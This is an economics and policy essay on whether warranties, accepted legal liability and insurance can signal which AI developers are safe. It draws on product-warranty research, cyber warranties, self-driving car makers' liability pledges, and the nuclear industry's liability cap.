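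Wehrt explains that competition can make a full warranty more useful. If unreliable sellers would pay an average of $100 per machine in warranty claims and reliable sellers $10, an unreliable seller could undercut a reliable one only if its machines cost at least $90 less to make.

AI developers mostly disclaim warranties, but they could have honest reasons for this, so buyers shouldn't automatically conclude the worst about them. Grossman's argument for that conclusion assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller, that the seller knows this chance, and that everyone can easily agree on whether the product has failed. A washing machine comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but an AI agent with access to a company's email does not.

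### When customers can cause the failure

Economists call it "moral hazard" when people behave differently because of who bears the loss from a failure. A fully insured buyer has less reason to look after the product, and a maker that owes nothing if the product fails has less reason to improve it. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, used both effects to explain why warranties usually cover only part of a loss.

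Suppose a failure costs $1,000. The buyer can take a precaution that costs $20 and lowers the chance of failure by three percentage points, which saves $30 on average. The maker can make an improvement with the same cost and the same effect. Both are worth doing. But if the warranty covers half the loss, each side saves only $15 by spending $20, so neither does it. No single percentage would get both sides to act, because the buyer will take the precaution only if the warranty covers a third of the loss or less, and the maker will make the improvement only if it covers two thirds or more.

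Sellers avoid some of this by setting different terms for different failures. The legal scholar George Priest argued in 1981 that a warranty assigns each risk to whichever side can prevent it more cheaply. The contracts Wehrt describes fit this idea. Many exclude aggressive or commercial use, and some lapse if the owner opens the casing, while parts deep inside the product often have longer cover. So an exclusion isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. In *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard*, Lutz (1989) found that when buyers choose how well to maintain a product, a seller may even signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price.

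Customers can do a lot to make an AI system fail, such as giving an agent their bank password, switching off the step in which it asks for permission, or retraining a model on bad data. A maker of washing machines rarely knows how people load them, but a developer that runs the model on its own computers may have records of what the customer asked for and which settings were on. Such a developer could promise to pay only if the customer had kept the recommended settings, and could check whether they had. A developer that lets customers download the model and run it themselves cannot check this.

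### Caps, exclusions and unclaimed payments

In the running example, the safe developer has a 1% chance of failure each year, the unsafe developer has a 10% chance, and each would gain $50 million a year from being believed safe. A promise to pay $1 billion in the event of failure is then worth making only for the safe developer. The table shows how small changes in the contract can undo this. In its last two rows, the unsafe developer's extra nine percentage points of risk are assumed to come from faults that it knows about and has not fixed, and both developers are assumed to share a 1% risk from faults nobody could have foreseen.

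| Guarantee | Average yearly cost to the safe developer | Average yearly cost to the unsafe developer | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion for any serious failure | $10 million | $100 million | Only the safe one |
| The same, capped at $10 million | $0.1 million | $1 million | Both |
| $1 billion, but customers claim only a fifth of it | $2 million | $20 million | Both |
| $1 billion, excluding known faults | $10 million | $10 million | Both |
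| $1 billion, covering known faults only | Nothing | $90 million | Only the safe one |

The capped guarantee fails the second of the five tests, because $1 million is a small price for $50 million worth of trust.

Unclaimed payments have the same effect as a cap. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, considers warranties when some buyers never make a claim. The unsafe developer would stop offering a $1 billion promise only if customers claimed more than half of what they were owed. A company can reduce the share claimed by making claims tedious, and outsiders who read only the promised amount wouldn't notice.

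A warranty that excludes known faults leaves out exactly the failures that distinguish careless developers from careful ones. If it covers only known faults, customers get less protection, but a careful developer can promise a very large payout because it expects to pay almost nothing. Such a guarantee is evidence that the developer fixes the faults it finds, but it gives no evidence about undiscovered dangers.

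### Do better products carry better warranties?

If reliable products do have better warranties, there are two possible reasons. Makers of products that were already reliable may offer more cover (selection), or makers may improve their products because they have to pay for failures (incentive). Buyers benefit either way, but only selection makes a warranty informative when the seller announces it. The incentive takes effect later, and only if the seller is able to improve the product.

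Studies of whether warranties signal product reliability have had mixed results. Wiener's *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?* (1985) found that warranty terms were related to reliability ratings in *Consumer Reports*, and Kelly (1988) agreed. Priest did not find that warranties were accurate signals, nor did Bryant and Gerner in two studies. Even where the relationship exists, a simple comparison cannot separate selection (makers of reliable products offer better warranties) from incentive (offering a warranty gives makers a reason to improve reliability).

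Warranties also serve purposes other than signalling, so a long warranty may reflect customers' worry about failures more than the maker's confidence in its product. *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties in the U.S. Server Market* (Chu and Chintagunta, 2009) divides the value of a server's warranty into insurance and price discrimination, which it identifies as the main reasons for offering warranties in that market. Price discrimination means charging more to customers who want more cover. *An empirical test of warranty theories* (Chu and Chintagunta, 2011) examines both servers and cars, and finds evidence for insurance and for "sorting", in which different buyers choose different cover.

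A seller with a poor reputation may have the most to gain from a long warranty. Guajardo Andrades (2012), in *Services in Manufacturing Industries*, estimated that the median American car buyer would pay about $850 for an extra year of warranty, or 2.5% of the average car price. A longer warranty raised demand more when the car's quality was lower. *Warranty signalling and reputation* (2001) models a newcomer competing with an established product. In this model, the less reliable product may carry the longer warranty because buyers know less about the newcomer.

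Hyundai's experience looks similar. In 1998, when its cars had a poor reputation in the United States, it began offering a ten-year, 100,000-mile warranty there on the engine and transmission. Its annual US sales rose from about 90,000 cars that year to about 400,000 in 2003. J.D. Power, which surveys owners about their first 90 days with a new car, counted 272 problems per 100 Korean-brand vehicles in 1998 and 117 in 2004, when the industry average was 119. A buyer in 1998 would have been right to expect the company to improve, but wrong to take the warranty as proof that its cars were already unusually reliable.

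The warranty was probably not the only cause, since Hyundai's management was already working hard on quality in those years. The full ten years also applied only to the first owner, so the company paid for repairs on fewer old cars than if later owners had received the same coverage. The prospect of paying for repairs evidently did not prevent every expensive mistake. Hyundai's engines had been under long warranty for well over a decade when, in 2015, it began recalling about a million cars in the United States because their engines could fail.

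### Aircraft engines paid for by the hour

Rolls-Royce offers airlines two ways to pay for engine maintenance. Under the traditional contract, the airline pays for parts and labour each time an engine needs work, so Rolls-Royce can earn more from an engine that breaks down often. Under the other, which the industry calls "Power by the Hour", the airline pays a fee for each hour flown and Rolls-Royce bears the cost of repairs, much as it would under a warranty.

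Guajardo Andrades compared the two using records from July 2002 to July 2007. The main analysis covered 305 engines, owned by 48 customers, that had been removed from an aircraft at least once for unplanned repairs. Nearly four in five were under the hourly contract, and these averaged 6,575 flying hours between unplanned removals, against 6,016 for the others. After an ordinary statistical adjustment for factors such as engine age, the difference shrank to a negligible 30 hours.

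But airlines had chosen their own contracts. An airline that expected to wear out its engines quickly had good reason to prefer a fixed hourly fee, just as people in poor health have good reason to buy insurance. After adjustment for this choice, the hourly contract added about 2,500 hours between unplanned removals and improved reliability by 25% to 40% across several versions of the model. Engines under the hourly contract also had scheduled maintenance more often, an average of 0.56 times in the five years compared with 0.35 for the others. That explains part of the gain, and the rest may come from more careful work at each visit.

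These results are good evidence that paying for performance changes a maker's behaviour, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the correction. The raw data show almost no effect, and the statistical model had no outside event, such as a lottery or a change in the law, that pushed some airlines into one contract for reasons unrelated to their engines. The benefit came from the incentive, because the engines were the same models under both contracts and an airline could not have inferred from the offer of an hourly contract that it was buying a better engine.

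Some AI companies sell in a similar way. Intercom, which makes customer service software, has charged 99 cents for each enquiry its AI agent resolves and nothing when the agent fails. This gives Intercom a reason to resolve more enquiries. However, it has counted an enquiry as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, and a customer given a confident wrong answer may well do that. A developer paid by the hour or by the task is rewarded for whatever the contract counts, which for AI is mostly useful work. A system can do a lot of useful work and still carry a small risk of doing something terrible.

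### Warranties on security software

Warranties from cybersecurity companies are the closest precedent for AI warranties. Customers can't easily judge a security product, attackers adapt to it, and a year without a breach may only mean that nobody attacked. In 2014 the security company WhiteHat promised to refund a customer who was hacked and to pay up to $250,000 of the resulting costs. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) counts fourteen such "cyber warranties", with limits as high as $5 million.

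*Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) shows how a buyer could infer from a security product's warranty how likely the vendor thinks a breach is. A vendor that charges $50,000 for a product with a $1 million warranty would lose money on the sale if it expected to pay out more than $50,000. If the warranty covers every breach, the vendor must therefore believe that the chance of a breach is at most 5%.

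The buyer can learn more by asking the price of extra cover. If the vendor wants another $30,000 to raise the limit from $1 million to $2 million, it probably puts the chance of a breach at about 3%. The buyer can make this estimate without knowing how the product works or what the vendor spent on it, but has to allow for the vendor's dislike of risk. The vendor may also fear a "cyber hurricane", Woods and Simpson's term for one event that hits many customers at once. It may charge extra for that risk, or go bankrupt if the event happens.

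Real contracts covered much less than those in the model. Woods and Moore examined fifteen in *Cyber warranties*, and ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered some of the costs of an attack, up to limits between $10,000 and $5 million, but none paid regulators' fines or compensated third parties. A company selling backups excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring company paid only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for months, even though cruder attacks should be easier to detect.

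Exclusions like these can matter more than the limit. Suppose a vendor makes $30,000 on each sale, and each customer has a 1% yearly chance of a breach if the product is good and 10% if it is bad. A warranty that pays $1 million for every breach would cost an average of $10,000 per customer for the good product and $100,000 for the bad one, so only a vendor with a good product would offer it. If exclusions rule out nine in ten breaches, the costs drop to $1,000 and $10,000, and either vendor could offer the warranty and still make a profit.

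One firm that reviewed customers' code excluded from its warranty any attack through a flaw that nobody knew about at the time. It identified known flaws using a public database and a list of 122 vulnerabilities. The warranty is still a fair test of the reviewer's care, because a careful reviewer should find known flaws and a careless one will miss some. This case resembles the last row of the table above. Woods and Moore concluded that cyber warranties transfer too little risk to repair the market, though they do discourage vendors from exaggerating what their products can do.

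Customers seem to like products that carry warranties. Woods collected about 13,600 buyers' ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and other devices. The five with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, and the others averaged 4.46. He reports that a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, but ratings of the same product are not independent, and with only five products under warranty, one or two popular ones could account for most of the gap. Buyers also rate things like helpful support, and Woods acknowledges that they struggle to judge how well a product prevents attacks, even after installing it.

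CrowdStrike, one of those five vendors, had offered up to $1 million since 2018 to customers who suffered a breach. In July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. No hacker was involved, so this was not a breach. A customer could have correctly read the warranty as a sign that CrowdStrike was confident it could stop hackers, but would have learned nothing from it about the risk of a faulty update.

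### What AI developers promise their customers

The main AI developers promise less than the security companies do. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for American consumers provided its services "as is", without a warranty that they were fit for any particular purpose, and limited its liability to $100 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms set a similar limit but counted only six months of fees. For someone paying $20 a month, OpenAI's limit came to $240. If a developer with a million such subscribers had to pay each of them that much after a serious failure, the total would be $240 million, less than half the $500 million needed to deter the unsafe developer in our example. The disclaimers also make it unlikely that customers would be owed anything.

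In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend certain paying customers sued for copyright infringement over AI-generated material, and would pay the resulting damages. This promise to cover a customer's legal losses, called an indemnity, is the only substantial one that business customers get. It comes with conditions, and Microsoft's customers, for example, must keep its content filters on and must not try to produce infringing material.

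A copyright indemnity is reasonable evidence that a developer expects few successful claims against its customers, or thinks the extra sales are worth the expense. Copyright owners have mostly sued the developers themselves, so the indemnity may add little to what a developer would spend on lawyers anyway. The cost also has almost no connection with safety, because a model that avoids copying novels could still help somebody make a weapon. If copyright claims would cost a safe and an unsafe developer $5 million a year each, both will offer the indemnity to gain $50 million in sales.

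The indemnities show that AI developers will accept an open-ended legal risk when customers insist on it and the company can roughly estimate the cost. Their refusal to guarantee anything else is harder to interpret. They may be uncertain about how customers will use the systems, or they may refuse because no large competitor offers more. Since nearly all developers refuse, a buyer can't use the refusal to distinguish between them.

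### Guarantees backed by an insurer

A small developer that promises to pay $1 billion may not have the money, but an insurer can make the promise believable by agreeing to pay. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered this kind of cover since 2018. An AI company guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re reimburses the company if the system falls short. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers businesses against claims over their AI tools' mistakes. Another new firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety and security standard.

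The trigger for a payment matters more than who pays it. Armilla's policy pays if a system performs worse than it did at the start of the cover, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This is useful to a business that depends on the chatbot. But the policy would not pay for a model that was dangerous when the cover began and is equally dangerous a year later, because its performance has not declined.

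Insurance can also stop a guarantee from working as a signal. Suppose the safe and unsafe developers each consider offering a $600 million guarantee, and the trust it would earn is worth $50 million a year to either of them. Without insurance, the guarantee would cost the safe developer an average of $6 million a year and the unsafe one $60 million, so only the safe one would offer it. Now suppose an insurer can't tell them apart and charges each the average, $33 million a year. Both will then offer the guarantee. Customers are better protected than before, but they can no longer use the guarantee to tell which developer is safe.

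The guarantee becomes informative again if the insurer examines each developer and charges according to what it finds. Outsiders then rely on the insurer's judgement, which has one advantage over a flat-fee auditor's because the insurer loses money if it is too generous. They would learn most from the premium. An insurer that charges $6 million for $600 million of cover thinks the chance of having to pay is about 1% at most, while one that charges $60 million may think it is close to 10%. If the developer publishes only a certificate of insurance, customers can't tell these cases apart.

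### A warranty that could separate AI developers

A warranty would be informative about safety only if it paid out for a specific dangerous failure that someone other than the developer could confirm. A promise that "the system will behave responsibly" is too vague, because the two sides would argue over whether it had been broken. A developer could promise to pay if its agent sends money without the confirmation that the customer's settings require, or deletes files outside the folder it was given. It could also promise to pay if its model gives instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who uses an attack method on a published list. Outside experts could add new methods to the list, and the developer could have 30 days to defend against each one before the warranty covered it.

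A warranty like this would mainly be evidence that the developer is careful. Like the code reviewer's list, it covers known flaws, so a developer that tests and repairs its models would rarely have to pay. A warranty against failures that nobody foresaw would be better evidence about the system itself, but the developer would be guessing how large its risk was, as Stockton Rush did with the Titan submersible.

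The promised sum would have to be large. If exclusions rule out half of each developer's failures and customers claim for half of the rest, the minimum in our example rises from $500 million to $2 billion. The developer would need insurance or money set aside to cover it, and should not be able to cancel the promise when a problem appears. The promise should also last long enough for failures to come to light, which could take years for a stolen model or a hidden flaw in generated code.

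A large buyer, such as a bank or a government department, could ask several developers to quote for the same guarantee at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, without having to purchase any of them. If one developer quoted an extra $1 million to raise the cover from $10 million to $100 million and another quoted an extra $15 million, the difference might indicate that the second developer considers large losses more likely, which the buyer could not have learned from either company's safety policy.

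## Accepting legal liability for harm

A warranty protects only the customer who bought the product. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no contract with the car's maker, and a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model's help has no contract with the model's developer. They can recover their losses only from a person or company that is liable, meaning legally obliged to compensate them. A developer that accepts liability therefore faces claims from strangers, and a court may decide afterwards how much it owes.

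The amount of liability can be hard to predict. In 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million as punishment.

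### What an acceptance adds to the law

A company's promise to accept liability is more credible in a contract that states whom it will pay and on what evidence than in a statement to journalists, because the company can easily qualify the statement later but would find the contract much harder to escape. The promise must also cover harms for which the company isn't already liable by law. Otherwise outsiders learn nothing from it, since careless companies have the same legal liability.

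Courts are still working out when companies are liable for what their AI systems do. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI-written search summaries, and an earlier case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. If the German ruling stands, a promise by Google to accept liability for its summaries in Germany would add no information about their safety, because Google would already be liable. Schneier also asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an AI agent buys something its customer didn't want. A binding promise to refund such purchases could be informative if the law doesn't already require refunds.

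A company can also signal that its system is safe by choosing a product for which it can't avoid liability. The maker of a car that needs a supervising driver can blame the driver for a crash, but a company running driverless taxis can't. Launching a driverless taxi service is therefore more expensive for a company whose cars crash more often.

### Volvo and Mercedes-Benz

Car makers have taken very different positions on liability.

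| Maker | Position | Main conditions | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, 2015 | Full liability in autonomous mode | The car must be driving itself | No such car on sale by the end of 2025 |
| Mercedes-Benz, 2022 | Responsibility for faults in Drive Pilot | The driver must take over when the car asks | Dropped from the 2026 S-Class |
| BYD, 2025 and 2026 | Pays for losses in automated parking, then in city driving | China only; for city driving, one year and correct use | First city-driving claim accepted in May 2026 |
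| Tesla | The driver is responsible under supervision | None | $243 million verdict, under appeal |

In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode (Korosec, *Volvo CEO*, 2015). His head of research, Peter Mertens, added that a manufacturer that refused "clearly implies" a lack of confidence in its technology (AM-online, *Volvo will accept liability for vehicles in autonomous mode*, 2015). Grossman makes the same argument about missing warranties. If every confident maker accepts liability, a refusal reveals that a maker lacks confidence.

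Volvo's promise to accept liability for its self-driving cars cost it nothing when it was made, because the company had none to sell. Volvo planned to test a fleet in Gothenburg in 2017 and later scaled the trial back. A company with much worse software could have made the same promise. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*, Volvo engineer Erik Coelingh explained that customers shouldn't bear the cost of a mistake in designing the brakes or writing the software. Car makers were already liable for defective brakes, so part of the promise may have only restated existing law.

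Mercedes put a car on sale with Drive Pilot, a system that let drivers read or watch a film in slow motorway traffic, provided they took over when asked. In March 2022, news outlets reported that the company would accept legal responsibility for crashes that happened while the system was driving. When Autovista24 asked Mercedes about this for *Mercedes-Benz to accept collision liability for autonomous-car technology faults* (2022), a spokesperson replied that a careless driver would still be liable and that the maker might be liable for a defective product. The same rules apply to ordinary cars, as Mercedes-Benz acknowledges in its *Legal framework*.

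The American contract offered even less. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the Changing Lanes newsletter whose author used to cite Mercedes as a model, found that the contract limited the company's liability for negligence and defects and sent disputes to private arbitration. Customers who had read only the headlines would have thought they had a promise, but the contract took it away. The contract couldn't limit claims by people in other cars, who hadn't signed it, but the announcement gave them no new rights either.

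Neither Volvo nor Mercedes appears to have paid a claim under its promise. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada, so there were few chances for a claim. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes left the system out of the 2026 S-Class because of complicated state rules and doubts about its value to customers. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW dropped a similar €6,000 option, citing weak demand. These withdrawals are poor evidence that either system was unsafe.

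### BYD's guarantee

Chinese car makers had already begun giving buyers insurance for assisted driving, with cover of up to several million yuan (Caixin Global, *Chinese carmakers roll out self-driving car insurance as drivers fret over liability*, 2025). In July 2025, BYD, China's largest car maker, went further and promised to pay for losses when cars with its God's Eye system parked themselves, without owners having to go through an insurer (The Standard, *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China*).

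On 28 May 2026 BYD (2026) extended the promise to city driving for one year. The cover is free and pays, without an upper limit, for repairs, injuries and damage to other people's property when the BYD driver is legally at fault. But drivers must first pass a test in BYD's app, and crashes on motorways or under ordinary cruise control aren't covered, according to Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* (2026). BYD itself inspects the car and decides whether the system or the driver caused the crash.

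The first claim came a day later, when a Denza, one of BYD's brands, scraped the car in front of it in Shenzhen. BYD agreed to pay the next afternoon. Internet Info Agency (2026) calls this the first time a car maker in China has borne the cost of a crash involving a supervised driving system. The payment is some evidence that BYD will keep its promise, but a scrape during the launch campaign was an easy claim to accept. A fatal crash in which BYD thought the driver had looked away would be a much harder test.

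An unsafe maker could perhaps afford the same guarantee. The insurer PICC put the average loss per vehicle in assisted-driving crashes at 47,000 yuan, or nearly $7,000. If one covered car in a hundred had such a crash each year, the guarantee would cost 470 yuan per car, and if one in ten did, it would cost 4,700 yuan. BYD charges 12,000 yuan for a version of the system with laser sensors, so even a system with the higher crash rate might be profitable, depending on what the hardware costs.

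The promise can also recover its cost by making customers more willing to use the system. BYD says the share of owners using automated parking rose from 21% to 93% after the first guarantee, according to China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026). But the lack of a cap makes the promise more credible, because a maker that knew of a deadly fault across its fleet would be taking an enormous risk. The guarantee is therefore reasonable evidence that BYD knows of no such fault, but it doesn't show whether the system is good or only mediocre.

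Huawei followed in June 2026 with cover for city driving, motorways and parking. Buyers from July get three years of cover, but the price after subsidies rose from 12,000 to 15,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent*. Huawei attributed the increase to hardware costs. If some of it pays for the guarantee, customers are funding the guarantee without seeing a separate charge.

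XPeng, NIO and Li Auto kept to insurance that customers pay for. XPeng charges 239 yuan a year for up to 1 million yuan of cover. If each crash cost 47,000 yuan, the premiums from about 200 cars would pay for one crash a year. An outsider can use the premium to estimate the crash rate, provided XPeng isn't subsidising it and other insurance doesn't pay first. BYD's promise doesn't allow this estimate because it is free and unlimited.

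A careful maker could refuse to match BYD's guarantee for several reasons, although Mertens would say that refusing reveals doubts about its system's safety. A smaller company has fewer cars over which to spread the risk, and one that buys its software from a supplier may not know enough about it to guarantee it. The driver also remains criminally responsible, whatever the company pays.

### Tesla and Waymo

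Tesla's manual makes drivers responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, even while they use Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Smy's *BYD to accept liability for accidents caused by its self-driving system* notes that BMW and Hyundai take the same position on their own systems. So Tesla's refusal to accept liability is fairly ordinary for a supervised system, although the name "Full Self-Driving" suggests more autonomy.

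As the Key Largo verdict shows, a company can't remove its liability to strangers by instructing its customers. Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A national association of property insurers also supports Tesla, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Insurers have their own reasons to dislike large verdicts, so their support is weak evidence that they consider Autopilot safe.

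Tesla is in a different position with its driverless taxis, because legal experts expect it to be liable for their crashes, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Tesla has also promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, which The Next Web expected no earlier than the last quarter of 2026. The terms for that product will show whether Tesla accepts liability for it. If owners may sleep on the way to work but are still liable for crashes, Tesla will have kept its old position on liability even though owners no longer supervise the car.

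Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, acts as the legal operator of its cars everywhere it runs them. Changing Lanes argues that accepting liability in this way shows which companies are confident, and that regulators should refuse a permit to any company that won't. Such a rule would help people injured in crashes, since they would have a single company to claim against. But once acceptance is compulsory, every company that wants a permit will accept, so outsiders could learn something only from a company's decision not to apply.

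Two companies can also bear similar liability and have very different safety records. Tesla's taxis in Austin reported 15 crashes in about 800,000 miles by March 2026, roughly four times the rate Tesla uses for human drivers, although an employee rode in many of the cars. Waymo's analysis of 170.7 million miles through December 2025 found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Passengers can learn far more from these records than from either company's legal position, but no such record exists for disasters that have never happened.

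### Companies that cannot pay

Tesla can pay $243 million, but many AI companies could not pay for a much larger disaster. A company that owes more than it owns is "judgment-proof", because a court can't collect the difference. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such companies take too little care because they ignore any harm beyond what they could pay for.

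Accepting liability is a weaker signal of safety when a company doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a safe company has a 1% chance of a failure each year, an unsafe company has a 10% chance, and each earns an extra $50 million a year if people believe it is safe. A failure would do $1 billion of harm, but each company has only $400 million in assets. Liability then costs the safe company an average of $4 million a year and the unsafe one $40 million. Both amounts are less than $50 million, so both companies would accept liability, and their acceptance wouldn't show which one is safe.

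| Harm from a serious failure | Developer's assets | Average yearly cost to the safe developer | Average yearly cost to the unsafe developer | Who accepts liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $400 million | $4 million | $40 million | Both |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | $100 million | Only the safe one |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $200 million | Only the safe one |
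| $100 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | Neither |

In the third row the signal works, but victims would recover at most 2% of their losses. In the last row a safe and very rich developer refuses liability because it would lose an average of $1 billion a year to gain $50 million, so its refusal would not be evidence that its system was dangerous. If the law or a contract limited its liability to $2 billion, only the safe developer would accept, as in the row above. A limit can therefore restore the signal, but it leaves most of the harm uncompensated.

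Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the unsafe developer could cut its annual chance of failure from 10% to 1% by spending $20 million a year. If a failure does $1 billion of harm, this would save the public an average of $90 million a year. A company with $400 million in assets would itself save $36 million, so it should spend the money. One with $200 million would save only $18 million, so it would be better off taking the risk. It would also have little reason to insure against losses it could never be made to pay.

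Outsiders should check which company has accepted liability, because a rich parent company can put a risky product into a subsidiary that has few assets. They could ask for a guarantee from the parent, or for money held where the developer cannot withdraw it.

No company could pay for the largest disasters that AI researchers worry about. At the $14.2 million per life used earlier, a million deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, and a developer with $500 billion in assets could pay only 3.5% of it. Suppose a safe developer of that size had a 0.01% yearly chance of causing such a disaster and an unsafe one had a 0.1% chance. Accepting liability would cost the safe developer an average of $50 million a year and the unsafe one $500 million. If public trust were worth $1 billion a year to each, both would accept liability, so accepting it would not show which one was safe. These figures overstate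 the average costs, because the disaster might destroy most of the company's value before anyone could collect.

As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If one $100 billion catastrophe is expected for every hundred lesser accidents of the same kind, adding $1 billion to the damages for each lesser accident would charge the developer for the whole risk in advance. Courts would need to estimate that ratio, which would be very difficult. The method also doesn't address disasters that happen without smaller accidents first.

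### The nuclear industry's cap

American companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the government wanted them to build nuclear power stations. Reactor makers and electricity companies told Congress that they would not go ahead if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the total compensation for an accident to $560 million, with private insurers providing $60 million and the government $500 million. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

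Critics have argued ever since that the industry's demand for a cap showed that it doubted reactors were safe. If a serious accident was nearly impossible, as its engineers claimed, unlimited liability should have cost almost nothing. The industry replied that insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on, and that $60 million was already a lot of insurance for one site.

A company that is confident its reactor is safe may still want a cap on its liability. Suppose it believed that a $7 billion accident had a one in a million chance of happening each year. Its expected loss would be only $7,000 a year, but its directors might still refuse to risk the company on that estimate. A company that privately thought its reactor was dangerous would want the cap even more. Since both would ask for a cap, the request is weak evidence of what a company believes about its reactor's safety.

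The excuse should weaken as insurers gain experience. Private cover has grown to $500 million a site, and since 1975 reactor owners have gradually replaced the government in covering the rest. If an accident costs more than the site's insurance covers, all the owners must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. But Congress has kept the cap on liability, most recently extending the law to 2065. Critics can reasonably ask why the industry still needs the cap after decades of operation.

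Removing the liability cap would not ensure that a company could pay what it owed. Japanese law set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 accident. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $200 billion, and the company survived only with government help.

Warnings that nobody will insure a new technology can also be wrong. Changing Lanes reports that in 1993 experts expected systems such as adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable unless the law limited liability. Car makers then sold them for decades without that protection. However, a fault in cruise control causes many separate crashes of roughly familiar size, and insurers can learn from each one. The largest AI risks are more like a nuclear reactor accident, which the industry hopes will never happen, so insurers would have little data to learn from.

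### What developers say about liability laws

Lawmakers have proposed both limiting and extending AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models, while Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed letting people sue over defective AI much as they can over other products. In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users when advanced models are misused. They argued that this liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

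Some large developers have asked for protection from liability. In comments to the White House in 2025, Google argued that developers often can't see or control how their models are used and should not be responsible when others misuse them. OpenAI suggested liability protections for companies that joined a voluntary federal programme.

WIRED reported that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill on AI developers' liability in spring 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability for harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

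Anthropic's opposition to the bill is weak evidence that it expects fewer disasters, because opposing a bill costs much less than accepting the liability it would remove. Suppose the protection would save the safe developer in our example $10 million a year and the unsafe one $100 million, and one company's opposition makes the bill two percentage points less likely to pass. Opposing it then costs the safe company an average of $200,000 a year and the unsafe one $2 million. Either would pay that for even a small part of the $50 million that public trust is worth.

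OpenAI's support is also an ambiguous signal. An unsafe developer has more to gain from protection from liability, but a safe one might want it for the same reason that a confident reactor owner wanted a liability cap. Support was probably unpopular with the public, so OpenAI presumably valued the protection or the prospect of uniform rules, but that doesn't show how likely it thought a disaster was.

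Competition can also affect developers' positions on liability laws. A developer that runs its models on its own computers can monitor misuse, but one that lets anybody download them can't, so strict liability for misuse would hurt the second more. The first might support such a law mainly to burden its rival. Companies' private requests to legislators would be somewhat better evidence of how they see their own risks, because they have less reason to try to impress the public in private.

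A developer that opposes a liability shield would be more convincing if it signed a binding promise never to use the shield against people its models harm, and set aside money or bought insurance to pay them. In our example, this would cost the unsafe developer $100 million a year, so only the safe one would do it. The promise would apply whether or not the bill passed, and it would not depend on how much influence the company had over the legislature.

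### Insurers as outside judges

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, and some have decided to avoid covering AI. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

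These exclusions suggest that insurers find AI hard to price, but they apply to safe and unsafe systems alike. Insurers also fear that AI, like a large cyberattack, could cause losses at many companies at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses triggered at once by an AI agent. An insurer could therefore refuse to cover a developer even if it thought that developer was very careful.

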